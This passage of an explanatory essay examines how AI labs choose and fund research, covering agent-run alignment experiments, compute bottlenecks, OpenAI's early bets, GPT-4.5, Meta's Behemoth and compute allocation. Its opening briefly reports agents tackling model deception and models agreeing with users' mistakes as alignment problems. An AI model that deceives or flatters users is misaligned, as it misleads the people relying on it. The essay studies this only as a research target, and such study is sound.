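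The size of the agents' advantage depends on the comparison. On deception, the agents closed 82% of the gap in one run, while six human researchers' methods closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

More trials did not always widen the search. On the problem of models agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. A lab that relies on agents like these could end up testing hundreds of ideas that all share one assumption.

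Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The team did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. All these problems also had a quick test of whether an idea was working, which a search for a breakthrough often lacks.

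### Whether compute is the limit

Cheap AI agents could help a lab learn more from the same compute by designing better small experiments, catching bugs before they ruin a run and rejecting weak ideas without testing them. But if new ideas need large tests regardless, adding agents will mostly mean more experiments waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to salaries and labs respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. A value above 1 means labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily. At zero, labs need them in fixed proportions, and hiring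 more people without adding compute produces no extra research.

One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and estimated an elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute of 2.58. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the study measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest models it could run. Those experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries because the largest models had grown so quickly. Labour may therefore replace compute easily or not at all, depending on whether research needs experiments that grow along with the largest models.

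The data are also weak, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI. If the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed, and says it is unclear whether experiments need to grow as the largest training runs do. The answer probably depends on the kind of research, with new network designs needing larger tests than new training data.

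The evidence on whether compute limits research is mixed. *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. They also probably hire the best researchers, so compute may not be the only reason for their success. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents running small research projects did no better with much faster chips. An automated reviewer's average score for their papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The agents' main weakness was designing experiments. This suggests that compute isn't what limits a poor experimenter, but it is little evidence about a good one with an idea that needs a large test.

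In the successive halving example, the benefit of having agents generate more ideas would depend on how little compute an informative test needs. Suppose agents raise the number of ideas from 64 to 256. If a test at a quarter of the previous smallest size is still informative, the lab can add an opening round that uses 256 × 0.25, or 64, units of compute. It then considers four times as many ideas with 25% more compute. If the smallest informative test still takes 1 unit, the opening round alone takes 256 units, as much as the whole original process.

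Testing 256 ideas instead of 64 would bring only a modest gain if the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, even if the tests were perfect. The best of 64 ideas is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 is about 2.8 above it. The gain could be much larger if a few ideas are far better than the rest, or smaller if the extra ideas are variations on the first 64.

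Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that progress is also limited by how hard it is to divide research into parts and combine the results. He argues that standard models of technological growth ignore this difficulty when they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. More agents can't start an experiment that depends on a result the lab is still waiting for.

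OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and thinks it may matter more as other obstacles shrink. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much improvements in AI currently speed up AI research. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more staff or compute if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made research 9% more productive since coding agents launched, though they think this figure has been rising.

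## What labs expected of the projects that succeeded and failed

A lab has to commit people and chips to a project long before it knows how the project will turn out. Outsiders rarely see what the lab expected at that point. OpenAI's early years are the main exception, because emails between its founders became public after Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018, sued the company. OpenAI (2024) released some of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects a larger set.

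Hindsight can't have affected emails that people wrote before the results came in. But many of the emails were to Musk, a major donor, so their writers had reason to sound confident. OpenAI also blacked out parts of the emails before publishing them.

### OpenAI's three bets of 2017

The self-play, robotics and language projects that Pachocki recalls side by side were far from equal at the time.

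In June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led OpenAI's research, sent Musk an update on its projects. He called self-play "a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). He reasoned that agents competing against equally good opponents always face a challenge of the right difficulty, so they can keep improving without limit. The main test was Dota 2, a video game for teams of five, and each Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores. The update also covered a robot hand meant to solve a Rubik's cube. It did not cover language models, and language came up only in an experiment where simulated agents tried to invent a language.

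Yet OpenAI already had a language project, and Sutskever had worked on it. Two months earlier, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever had published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a network for a month on four chips to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was positive. In its announcement, OpenAI called this a surprise that nobody fully understood. Pachocki now considers this line of work the most notable of the three.

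Self-play was still the favourite in January 2018, when Greg Brockman told Musk that it gave OpenAI a "credible path" in software. In December 2018, six months after OpenAI published GPT-1, Sam Altman began an update with Dota and the robot hand. He then reported fast progress on language and hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year.

OpenAI's use of compute also suggests that language was a minor bet. By its own figures, GPT-1 took 0.96 petaflop/s-days to train, and the Dota system that beat the world champions in 2019 took about 770, roughly 800 times as much. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 calculations a second for a day.) The Dota system needed more partly because a game-playing system has to generate its own data by playing. But if OpenAI had expected language to matter most, it would probably have trained GPT-1 on more than eight chips. By 2020 OpenAI had changed its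 mind, and it used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train GPT-3.

The emails also contain forecasts with dates. OpenAI selected the emails to win an argument about its corporate structure, presumably without caring whether the forecasts had come true. The forecasts are therefore a fairer sample than the predictions people choose to remember.

| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Master one-on-one Dota within a month | Beat top players in August, a month late |
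| June 2017 | Robot hand solves a cube or does one of two other tricks within six months | Solved a cube in October 2019, almost two years late |
| July 2017 | Solve "adversarial examples" (inputs altered to fool a network) by the end of August | Still unsolved |
| July 2017 | Robotics "completely solved" within three years | Still unsolved |
| July 2017 | AI proves a long-standing theorem and consistently wins programming contests within three years | Both happened, but years late |
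| July 2017 | Convincing chatbots within three years | Debatable in 2020, clear by late 2022 |
| December 2018 | Final Dota match against professionals, with no restrictions, by March 2019 | Beat the world champions in April 2019, with a restricted choice of characters |
| December 2018 | Short stories and a good dialogue bot in 2019 (a hope) | GPT-2 wrote short passages in 2019; the dialogue bot took until 2022 |

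Both Dota forecasts were nearly right, and both were about a system that already worked fairly well. The robotics forecasts were far too optimistic. Sutskever and his colleagues were often right about what AI would eventually do, but their dates were much too inaccurate to base a budget on.

### What became of robotics

The robot hand solved the cube in 2019, though with a different learning algorithm from the one in Sutskever's update. It succeeded 60% of the time on cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% on the hardest ones. OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020. It announced this in July 2021 and said that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, were bringing faster progress. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, also cited a lack of training data.

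In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025), Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, recalls the project as a demonstration of the power of machine learning, with no commercial aim. That may well be how he saw it, but the promises in the July 2017 email went far beyond a demonstration.

McGrew adds that some ideas from robotics later helped with language models. One likely example is PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017 and used to train the Dota system, the robot hand and later ChatGPT. So the projects that OpenAI had overrated helped its work on language models, which it had underrated. Judging those projects only by their stated goals would miss much of their value, which nobody could have predicted in 2017.

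### The transformer and ChatGPT

Eight Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) as a better way to translate text. They trained their largest model for three and a half days on eight chips. In the paper's conclusion, they wrote that they were "excited about the future of attention-based models" and planned to try the design on images, audio and video. This is good evidence from the time that they expected the method to spread beyond translation, but not that they expected nearly every leading language model to use it.

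Google as a whole seems to have expected less. Steven Levy interviewed the team for *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI* (*Wired*, 2024). Several members said their bosses had rarely asked for updates, though Jakob Uszkoreit said the team knew their work might be quite a big deal. The interviews took place seven years later, when everyone involved had reason to remember expecting success.

Sutskever's memory of OpenAI's reaction to the transformer differs from a document written at the time. He told the podcast *Eye on AI* in 2023 that the transformer's advantages had been obvious to his team the day after the paper appeared. But in January 2018, seven months after the paper, Brockman sent Musk a list of what he considered the top ten AI breakthroughs of the past five years. The list included two entries on translation but not the transformer. Sutskever could still be right about his own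 team, since GPT-1 did use a transformer. The list suggests, though, that not all of OpenAI's leaders saw how important the transformer's advantages were.

ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI. The company launched it in November 2022 as a free "research preview" to collect feedback. The model behind it came from a series that had finished training early that year. Hao and Warzel (2023) report in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that some employees bet beforehand on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

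The bets are better evidence than a memory of being surprised, because people made them in numbers before the launch, even if the story came out a year later. But they were about popularity, not whether the technology worked. The staff knew what the model could do, and so did many outside developers, who had been paying to use similar models for months. Szymon Sidor, an OpenAI researcher, recalls in OpenAI's *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025) that ChatGPT felt to him like a slightly better Google. He was surprised instead by some of GPT-4's answers.

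ChatGPT only partly fits the definition of a decisive capability breakthrough, because it made an existing ability much easier to use. But it changed what rivals worked on more than almost any research result has. A lab that could perfectly predict the results of its experiments would still not have foreseen that effect.

### Reasoning models

The case that labs can foresee a breakthrough is much stronger for reasoning models. Pachocki writes that after the first RLSlow results in mid-2023, he and a colleague spent the night at the office trying to absorb the idea that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first product of this work, in September 2024.

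He wrote this three years later, but some evidence from the time supports it. In November 2023, Reuters reported that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve school-level mathematics problems and that the results had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters later reported that this project had become o1. At least some staff therefore expected a large advance about ten months before the release, when the system's visible achievements were still modest. Their confidence was justified, since OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad and o1 solved 74%.

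McGrew dates the expectation even earlier. He says that after GPT-3 finished training in 2020, the plan was "fairly obvious internally": more pretraining, models that could handle images and eventually operate a computer, and experiments with letting models use more compute when answering. Serious work on reasoning began in 2021. OpenAI's publications support that date. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues had a model write many solutions to a problem and trained a second model to choose the best one.

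That method differs from the one behind o1, which used reinforcement learning to improve the model's own chain of reasoning. OpenAI seems to have known for about three years that it wanted models to reason, without knowing which method would work. Once it had the method, some next steps were easy to see. McGrew says that while training o1, the team already knew it wanted reasoning models to use tools such as web search. Adding tool use still took about six months.

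OpenAI had foreseen the technical result unusually well, but its lead was much shorter than three years of preparation might suggest. McGrew says that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had reasoning models within a few months.

### Two very large models that disappointed

During this work, OpenAI was also preparing GPT-4.5, code-named Orion. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that Orion was originally supposed to be GPT-5. Epoch AI also considers this likely in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

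We can't tell from the name GPT-4.5 whether OpenAI planned a half step up from GPT-4 or planned a full step and fell short. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the OpenAI staff who built the model, quotes one of them as saying that each whole number in the series stood for about 100 times as much compute. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which is half a step because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold increase.

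According to Timewell, a Japanese company that summarised the discussion, OpenAI began derisking runs a year before the main run. The team started from GPT-4's design and added one change at a time, checking that each still helped as the models grew. The main run then took months and probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

GPT-4.5 seems to have succeeded by the measure its team cared about most, which was loss. One participant in the discussion called predictable loss a defining feature of the GPT approach and said that lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. Mowshowitz notes that in the loss figures OpenAI published in 2026, GPT-4.5 scores about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI did not fully retrain a base model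 again until GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's statements at the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 were mixed. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". But Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" (*OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*), and OpenAI released it as a research preview. Palazzolo, Holmes and Muppidi, in *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Underwhelms; Is Poolside Worth $5 Billion?*, observed that OpenAI went out of its way to lower expectations. Companies don't usually lower expectations for a model that has met their hopes.

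The main problem with GPT-4.5 was that another OpenAI project had done better. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, when GPT-4.5 probably finished training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new reasoning methods let a lab get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training does no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of training with the new methods. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks.

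OpenAI went ahead with GPT-4.5's final training run about a year after seeing its first promising results on reasoning. That wasn't necessarily a mistake. In GPT-4.5's launch note, OpenAI called pretraining and reasoning complementary, and a better pretrained model should also make a better reasoner. But the decision suggests that OpenAI couldn't tell from the excitement of mid-2023 how much more a dollar spent on reasoning research would bring than a dollar spent on pretraining. To choose between projects, a lab has to compare them as well as forecast each one correctly.

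OpenAI used what it learned from the project in later work. In the same discussion, in April 2025, the staff estimated that five to ten people could now retrain a model as good as GPT-4, a job that had originally taken much of the company. OpenAI also returned to large pretraining runs in 2026 with much better results, so it would have been wrong to conclude from GPT-4.5 in 2025 that pretraining was finished.

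Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth project went worse. When Meta previewed the model in April 2025, before training had finished, it called Behemoth its most powerful model and one of the smartest in the world. The model had almost two trillion parameters, and Meta was training it on 32,000 chips. Meta reported that it scored higher than GPT-4.5 on several mathematics and science benchmarks.

In May, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth's release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Some staff doubted that it was enough of an improvement over earlier versions to release. By July, Meta had finished training it, but teams had stopped testing it, according to the *New York Times*. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but they appeared within months of the events, and Meta's confident announcement is still on record. Epoch AI says that Behemoth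 didn't clearly outperform rivals' best models, although it used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4.

Meta did use the unfinished Behemoth to help train Maverick, a smaller model that it released on the day of the announcement. But despite having plenty of money, chips and experience, Meta held back a model it had publicly committed to, only weeks after it had data suggesting success. The benchmark scores were accurate enough to publish, but they were a poor guide to whether the model was worth releasing.

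### Who saw scaling coming

Scaling is the best counterexample to these surprises. A few people believed early on that simple methods would keep improving with more compute and data, acted on that belief, and were right.

Some researchers published their evidence at the time. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu before joining OpenAI. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei and colleagues, 2015) reports that the system's error rate fell by about 40% for every tenfold increase in training data. In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues, also at Baidu, published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which reports similar regularities in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech.

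Sutskever's emails show that he changed his mind about the importance of computing power. In February 2016, he told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that large computing clusters were well worth having but played "a less important role". By June 2017, he believed that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later, he wrote that neural networks had been the right approach all along and had only needed modern hardware. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. He held this view of computing power well before GPT-3 made it popular, and it contributed a lot to OpenAI's later success.

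But even the best of these forecasts were about a direction of research, not a specific project. Sutskever wrote his most confident emails about compute in the same weeks as his emails about self-play and robots, and he expected AGI to come from experiments "in a competitive multiagent simulation". He also believed that breakthroughs came from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of their ideas if they have to wait longer. That rule would have counted against the line of research that succeeded, since the review model he had just published had taken a month to train and GPT-1 would take a month too.

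Amodei says much the same about his own foresight. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel about a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued there that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic things, such as the amount of compute, the amount and breadth of the data, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scales. He stresses that the document wasn't about language models in particular, which were "one among many things" at the time.

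The hypothesis did help somewhat in choosing projects. Amodei recalled in an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), that many people saw robotics as a counterexample to scaling. He thought robotics merely lacked data, and that the pattern was the same within the data available. Anyone who reasoned this way had grounds to prefer language, where data was plentiful. But the same reasoning makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a supporter can always blame a failure on missing data.

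GPT-1 convinced Amodei about language, since it could learn many other tasks with a little extra training. So his confidence in the particular project came after its first good result, as Pachocki's did with RLSlow. His confidence was still limited in 2019, when he saw language models scale. He told Patel that he then put the chance that this would lead to extremely capable AI at about 50%, which he thought was much higher than other people's estimates.

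Believing in the general direction still helped. It led OpenAI to look for more money and chips in 2017, so that it could scale up language models quickly once they began to work. Google had far more chips than OpenAI and had invented the transformer, and Baidu had published the scaling curves, but neither was the first to scale up language models. OpenAI's early believers didn't need to know which of their three projects would succeed, as long as all three could use the same computers.

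Being right about the direction can also be useless for a long time. The blog New Savanna quotes a researcher who spent months designing elegant networks. In early 2021, a simple system with far more pretraining compute beat them. He then discovered that the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued for the importance of raw computing power in a 1976 essay. A lab that had relied entirely on Moravec's argument when the essay appeared would have gone bankrupt decades before the approach worked.

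### How far to trust memories

Much of this history depends on what people remembered years later, and their memories don't always agree. McGrew, for example, says that when he, Amodei, Sutskever and Radford looked at GPT-3 together in 2020, the need for much more pretraining was clear. But Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he had wondered in 2020 whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than continuing to scale up. He says he was "not prescient" about how much further scaling would go.

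Amodei's account is probably more reliable on this point, because it makes him look less farsighted. McGrew's description of the plan as obvious in 2020 also fits the argument he was making in his interview, that the fundamental ideas for AGI already exist. Both could be right if the group agreed on the plan and Amodei kept his doubts to himself.

Amodei's dates also conflict. He says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote his 2017 document, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have been thinking of the internal project, which he says Radford was working on in 2017, or he may have the year wrong. If he wrote the document after seeing GPT-1's results, it was partly an interpretation of them and not purely a forecast.

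Such memories are better evidence of what people now consider important than of how confident they were at the time. That doesn't mean they are dishonest. Amodei, for example, volunteers that he has been wrong about most things, and thinks that being right about 10% of them puts a person well ahead of others.

### The bets nobody remembers

No one has counted how many equally confident bets failed, but examples are easy to find. In December 2016, OpenAI launched Universe, a platform for training general AI on more than a thousand games and websites, and abandoned it less than a year and a half later. In 2017, Geoffrey Hinton, who had believed in neural networks for decades while most of the field doubted them, and two colleagues at Google published a new design called capsule networks. It appeared a few months after the transformer and attracted a great deal of attention, but was never widely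 used. A manager at Google who backed the researcher with the best record of unpopular but correct beliefs could easily have chosen capsules over the transformer.

Pessimists make confident mistakes too. In a December 2018 email, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google and DeepMind at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI had already trained the model that led to GPT-2, which came out less than two months later. He could still argue that his condition was met, because Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

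Forgetting failed bets can make early believers look far better than they were. Suppose 50 researchers make confident bets and five of them are right. If people remember all five successes but only one in ten of the 45 failures, about 53% of the bets they remember will have succeeded, although only 10% of all the bets did.

The disappointments described here are known because Meta had already announced Behemoth, OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, and the robot hand was famous. Most failed projects end quietly inside the company, and even people close to a lab may not hear about them. Sutskever's update of June 2017 mentioned "a few more cool smaller projects", which he promised to report on as they produced significant results. The language work may have been one of them. If so, Musk would not have been told about OpenAI's most important project because it had not succeeded yet, and he would never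 have heard about some of the others that failed.

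## How labs divide computing power among projects

A lab has to divide up its chips before it knows which projects will succeed, because every team wants chips now. At OpenAI, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, decides with Pachocki who gets them. Chen described how they decide in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), where he also said that researchers try to make "backroom deals" for chips.

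### Ranking 300 projects

Every one to two months, Chen and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of all of OpenAI's research projects, about 300 in total. They try to understand each project as well as they can, then rank them all with the company's main research plan in mind. They tell the research staff of about 500 people what the priorities are and allocate compute accordingly. Chen said the hardest decisions are when he has to tell a team "this is a project that we just can't fund right now".

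Chen and Pachocki can't examine 300 projects closely this often. Half an hour on each would take 150 hours, or almost four working weeks, for every ranking. They presumably rely heavily on what team leaders tell them and on early results. Most ideas at OpenAI start as small experiments, according to a former employee quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), so they often have some data on a project when they rank it.

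The data that labs use to rank projects can be wrong. In a16z's joint interview *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), Chen and Pachocki talked about software bugs that go unnoticed for months and invalidate every experiment run in that time. OpenAI had several such problems while developing its first reasoning models and its larger pretrained models. Even someone with excellent judgment would have ranked some of the affected projects too low during those months.

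### Big bets and flexible pools

In June 2026, Chen said in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that OpenAI was "really focusing our bets" and that its leaders were giving more direction on how to use compute.

OpenAI's overall research plan stays fairly stable. It covers pretraining, reinforcement learning, and a third area that combines alignment (getting models to behave as intended) with other later training. In each area, the lab tries both to scale up its existing methods and to find new ones that would scale better. The details change more often, and Chen uses each round of compute allocation to check whether chips and people are going to the most important work.

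Each research group then ties about three to five bets to the main plan, and the leaders give these bets large blocks of compute. Managers also get flexible pools of compute, which they can use for projects they believe in or to adjust the amounts the leaders set. Chen says he doesn't like to micromanage and that researchers can change the leaders' minds with "cold hard evidence". Some parts of the main plan began as projects the leaders hadn't asked for.

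If OpenAI has one group for each of the three areas, this makes 9 to 15 big bets. Under the earlier assumptions about 300 projects, a manager who picks the better of two projects 64% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of including the best project in a list of 15. At 80% accuracy, which is about what small experiments achieved when researchers compared training data, the chance would be about 85%. A bet can contain many projects, so OpenAI's real choice is less narrow than this. But such a large improvement in the odds is a strong reason to run small tests on many ideas before choosing the big bets.

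OpenAI also reviews bets that fail, according to Summify's *Cooking with OpenAI’s Research Chief*, a machine-written summary of the June interview. Staff ask whether the idea mattered less than they had thought, somebody found a better approach, or they discovered something else along the way. They write up what they learned, which saves others from repeating the work and sometimes gives them an idea to build on. Recording failures would also make the company's history less prone to selection bias. Researchers who take big risks are still expected to produce a major success occasionally.

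### Concentrating or exploring

OpenAI has long considered both strategies. According to thesephist's second-hand note on an interview with Sam Altman, Altman's rule is to scale up the next big thing once it is clearly in view and use the remaining effort to search for novelty. The rule leaves open how much effort should go to that search.

Pachocki favours giving scaling a large share of compute. In Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he said that OpenAI now sets aside a large part of its compute for the methods it considers most scalable, even when this isn't the most efficient use of the chips. There is always a good reason to take some of that compute away, because a little would speed up many smaller projects. But if the leaders did so each time, they might never finish the experiments they think matter most. To set priorities,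 Pachocki asks whether OpenAI understands a method, whether it will scale, and whether later work can build on it.

Pachocki also has a newer reason to concentrate compute. AI models now do so much of the research that the quality of the current model affects the speed of every project. He says a research organisation should normally try not to focus too much on immediate quality, but that this is changing. On this view, a long-term project that loses compute to work on the current model makes up some of the loss later, because it can use better coding agents.

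Concentrating on one general method can help the projects a lab has dropped. Bob McGrew told Sequoia Capital that a company such as Physical Intelligence can now get robots to do many jobs within months, including folding laundry and packing egg crates, whereas OpenAI spent years on the Rubik's cube alone. He credits language models and better systems for interpreting images. If he is right, moving chips from robotics to language may have led to useful robots sooner than more robotics research would have.

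One reason to explore is that lab leaders are often wrong about which direction will work. Pachocki expected AI that generates something like video to take off before text. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an edited version of the same interview, he says he had thought OpenAI would have to make trade-offs to keep its long-term text research going. Luckily, OpenAI didn't have to rely entirely on that forecast.

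Chen argues that a small update might put a lab ahead of its rivals for a few weeks or months, but finding the next major method matters far more because the lab that finds it also understands the related ideas first. He gives the example of reasoning research at OpenAI. Pretraining and existing post-training methods were both working well, so even people inside the company asked why it should invest in anything else. Chen credits Pachocki, Sutskever and others with insisting on the investment, and says it still took a lot of effort to get the whole company to support it.

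Sutskever now thinks the whole field needs to explore more. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a research company, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that another age of research was beginning. He expected that increasing the scale of AI models 100-fold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. He didn't say which ideas he thought were missing, and he has a stake in the claim because his company depends on such ideas existing.

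OpenAI's large pretraining runs of 2026 went much better than GPT-4.5, which is evidence against the view that scale helps little. But a better training recipe probably also contributed a lot, and nobody has published a comparison that separates its effect from that of scale.

Other labs' leaders have said less about how they divide their effort. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in late 2025 that about half of its effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected both to be necessary. He didn't say whether he was counting people or chips, and a better method for scaling could count as scaling or innovation. Amodei's view that clever techniques matter little compared with compute and data suggests that Anthropic leans towards scaling, but it doesn't show how the company divides its computing power.

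OpenAI's success also doesn't prove that concentrating computing power is the better strategy. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, notes that the OpenAI of 2020 had far fewer resources than DeepMind or Google Brain, and bet heavily on scaling just as it suddenly began to work. A small lab probably had to concentrate its resources to compete at all, but one that bet as heavily on the wrong idea would have had little left for another attempt.

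### The dispute at OpenAI

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The article drew on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees, and also appeared in *The Irish Times* as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said those who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused, or got too little compute to test their ideas properly. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said that original research was "quite tough" and that life outside the central teams was becoming more political. A former senior employee recalled feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main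 bets".

Competition was part of the reason. In December 2025, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Another former employee said that a race like this often requires a company to do what it knows best and expect that to work.

Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January 2026. He had wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing language model design was more promising. Tworek said in Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* that he had found it hard to keep doing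 high-risk work at the company.

Three months later, Pachocki agreed that continual learning was the goal, but said he was "a little bit confused" by the excitement about it, because OpenAI was already working towards it. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from examples in its instructions, and OpenAI has since used reinforcement learning to help its models learn this way more efficiently. This kind of learning leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model loses what it learned once the text is no longer in its input. Pachocki expects more ideas and more scale to bring further progress.

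The two men therefore seem to have shared a goal but disagreed about how to reach it. Experts found this kind of choice difficult when researchers tested them. Tworek's success with reasoning counts in his favour, but one correct unpopular bet doesn't guarantee a second, as Hinton's capsule networks show. Pachocki had also backed reasoning early, so trusting whoever was right last time wouldn't have settled the argument.

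Chen rejected the *Financial Times*'s account. He said that foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on long-term questions. His reply and the employees' complaints could both be accurate, because most long-term research could be about language models, and the number of projects doesn't show how much compute each one gets. For example, if 12 big bets shared 50% of the compute and 288 other long-term projects shared 10%, each big bet would get about 4.2% and each of the others about 0.035%, a 120-fold difference. Long-term research would still get most of the compute, as Chen said, even if nearly all the researchers outside the big bets were short of chips.

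Chen's later comments support part of what the employees said. In June, he described fewer bets and more direction from the top. He also said there were probably few big new bets left to make before AI models can come up with more of the innovations themselves. OpenAI has since cut Sora as well, a decision Altman and Brockman discussed in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*.

OpenAI isn't the only lab in this position. Fortune (2026) reports that the established AI labs often complain that they don't have enough data centre capacity for research without an immediate use. Even a lab that spends billions of dollars on compute has to reject some ideas if its big experiments can use all the chips it buys.

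### How allocation can confirm itself

A lab's decisions about compute can make its own forecasts come true. Suppose it has 20 equally good ideas, each with a 30% chance of working if it gets 50 units of compute and no chance if it gets less. The managers pick ten ideas at random and give them 50 units each, while the other ten get 5 units each. On average, three of the chosen ideas succeed and none of the others do. The managers would look like good judges of ideas, even though they chose at random.

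The lab also learns very little from projects that get too little compute. Suppose that 30 of 100 ideas would work, that a full test detects a working idea 90% of the time and a small test only 20% of the time, and that neither test ever makes a bad idea look good. The small test finds 6 working ideas, so 24 of the 94 ideas that fail it (26%) would still work. The full test finds 27, so only 3 of the 73 that fail it (4%) would work. Failing the small test should barely change anyone's opinion of an idea, since its chance of working falls only from 30% to 26%. But both kinds of failure can easily look the same in a ranking. Write-ups of failed projects could help if they record how much compute each idea got. Otherwise, a later reader may wrongly conclude that someone has already tested the idea properly.

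The complaint that researchers got too little compute to test their ideas is therefore more serious than the complaint that OpenAI turned some projects down, because turning a project down at least saves the compute. In the example, the ten projects given too little compute used 50 units in total and produced no successes. Those 50 units would have been enough for one more proper test.

Some of OpenAI's other practices could strengthen the effect. Chen and Pachocki influence which abilities the company builds tests for, so a favoured direction is more likely to have a test that shows its progress. Chen also says that experienced managers judge researchers partly by whether they have ideas the managers would have had themselves. This may be a good way to recognise talent, but it also tends to promote people who share the managers' assumptions. If researchers need hard evidence to change the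 leaders' minds, those with the least compute will have the most trouble getting it.

A project's share of computing power does not fully determine whether it succeeds. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on only eight chips, and the results led it to spend far more on language. Meta's Behemoth fell short despite having plenty of compute. A lab is most likely to miss a good idea by giving it too little compute when the idea shows its value only in a large test.

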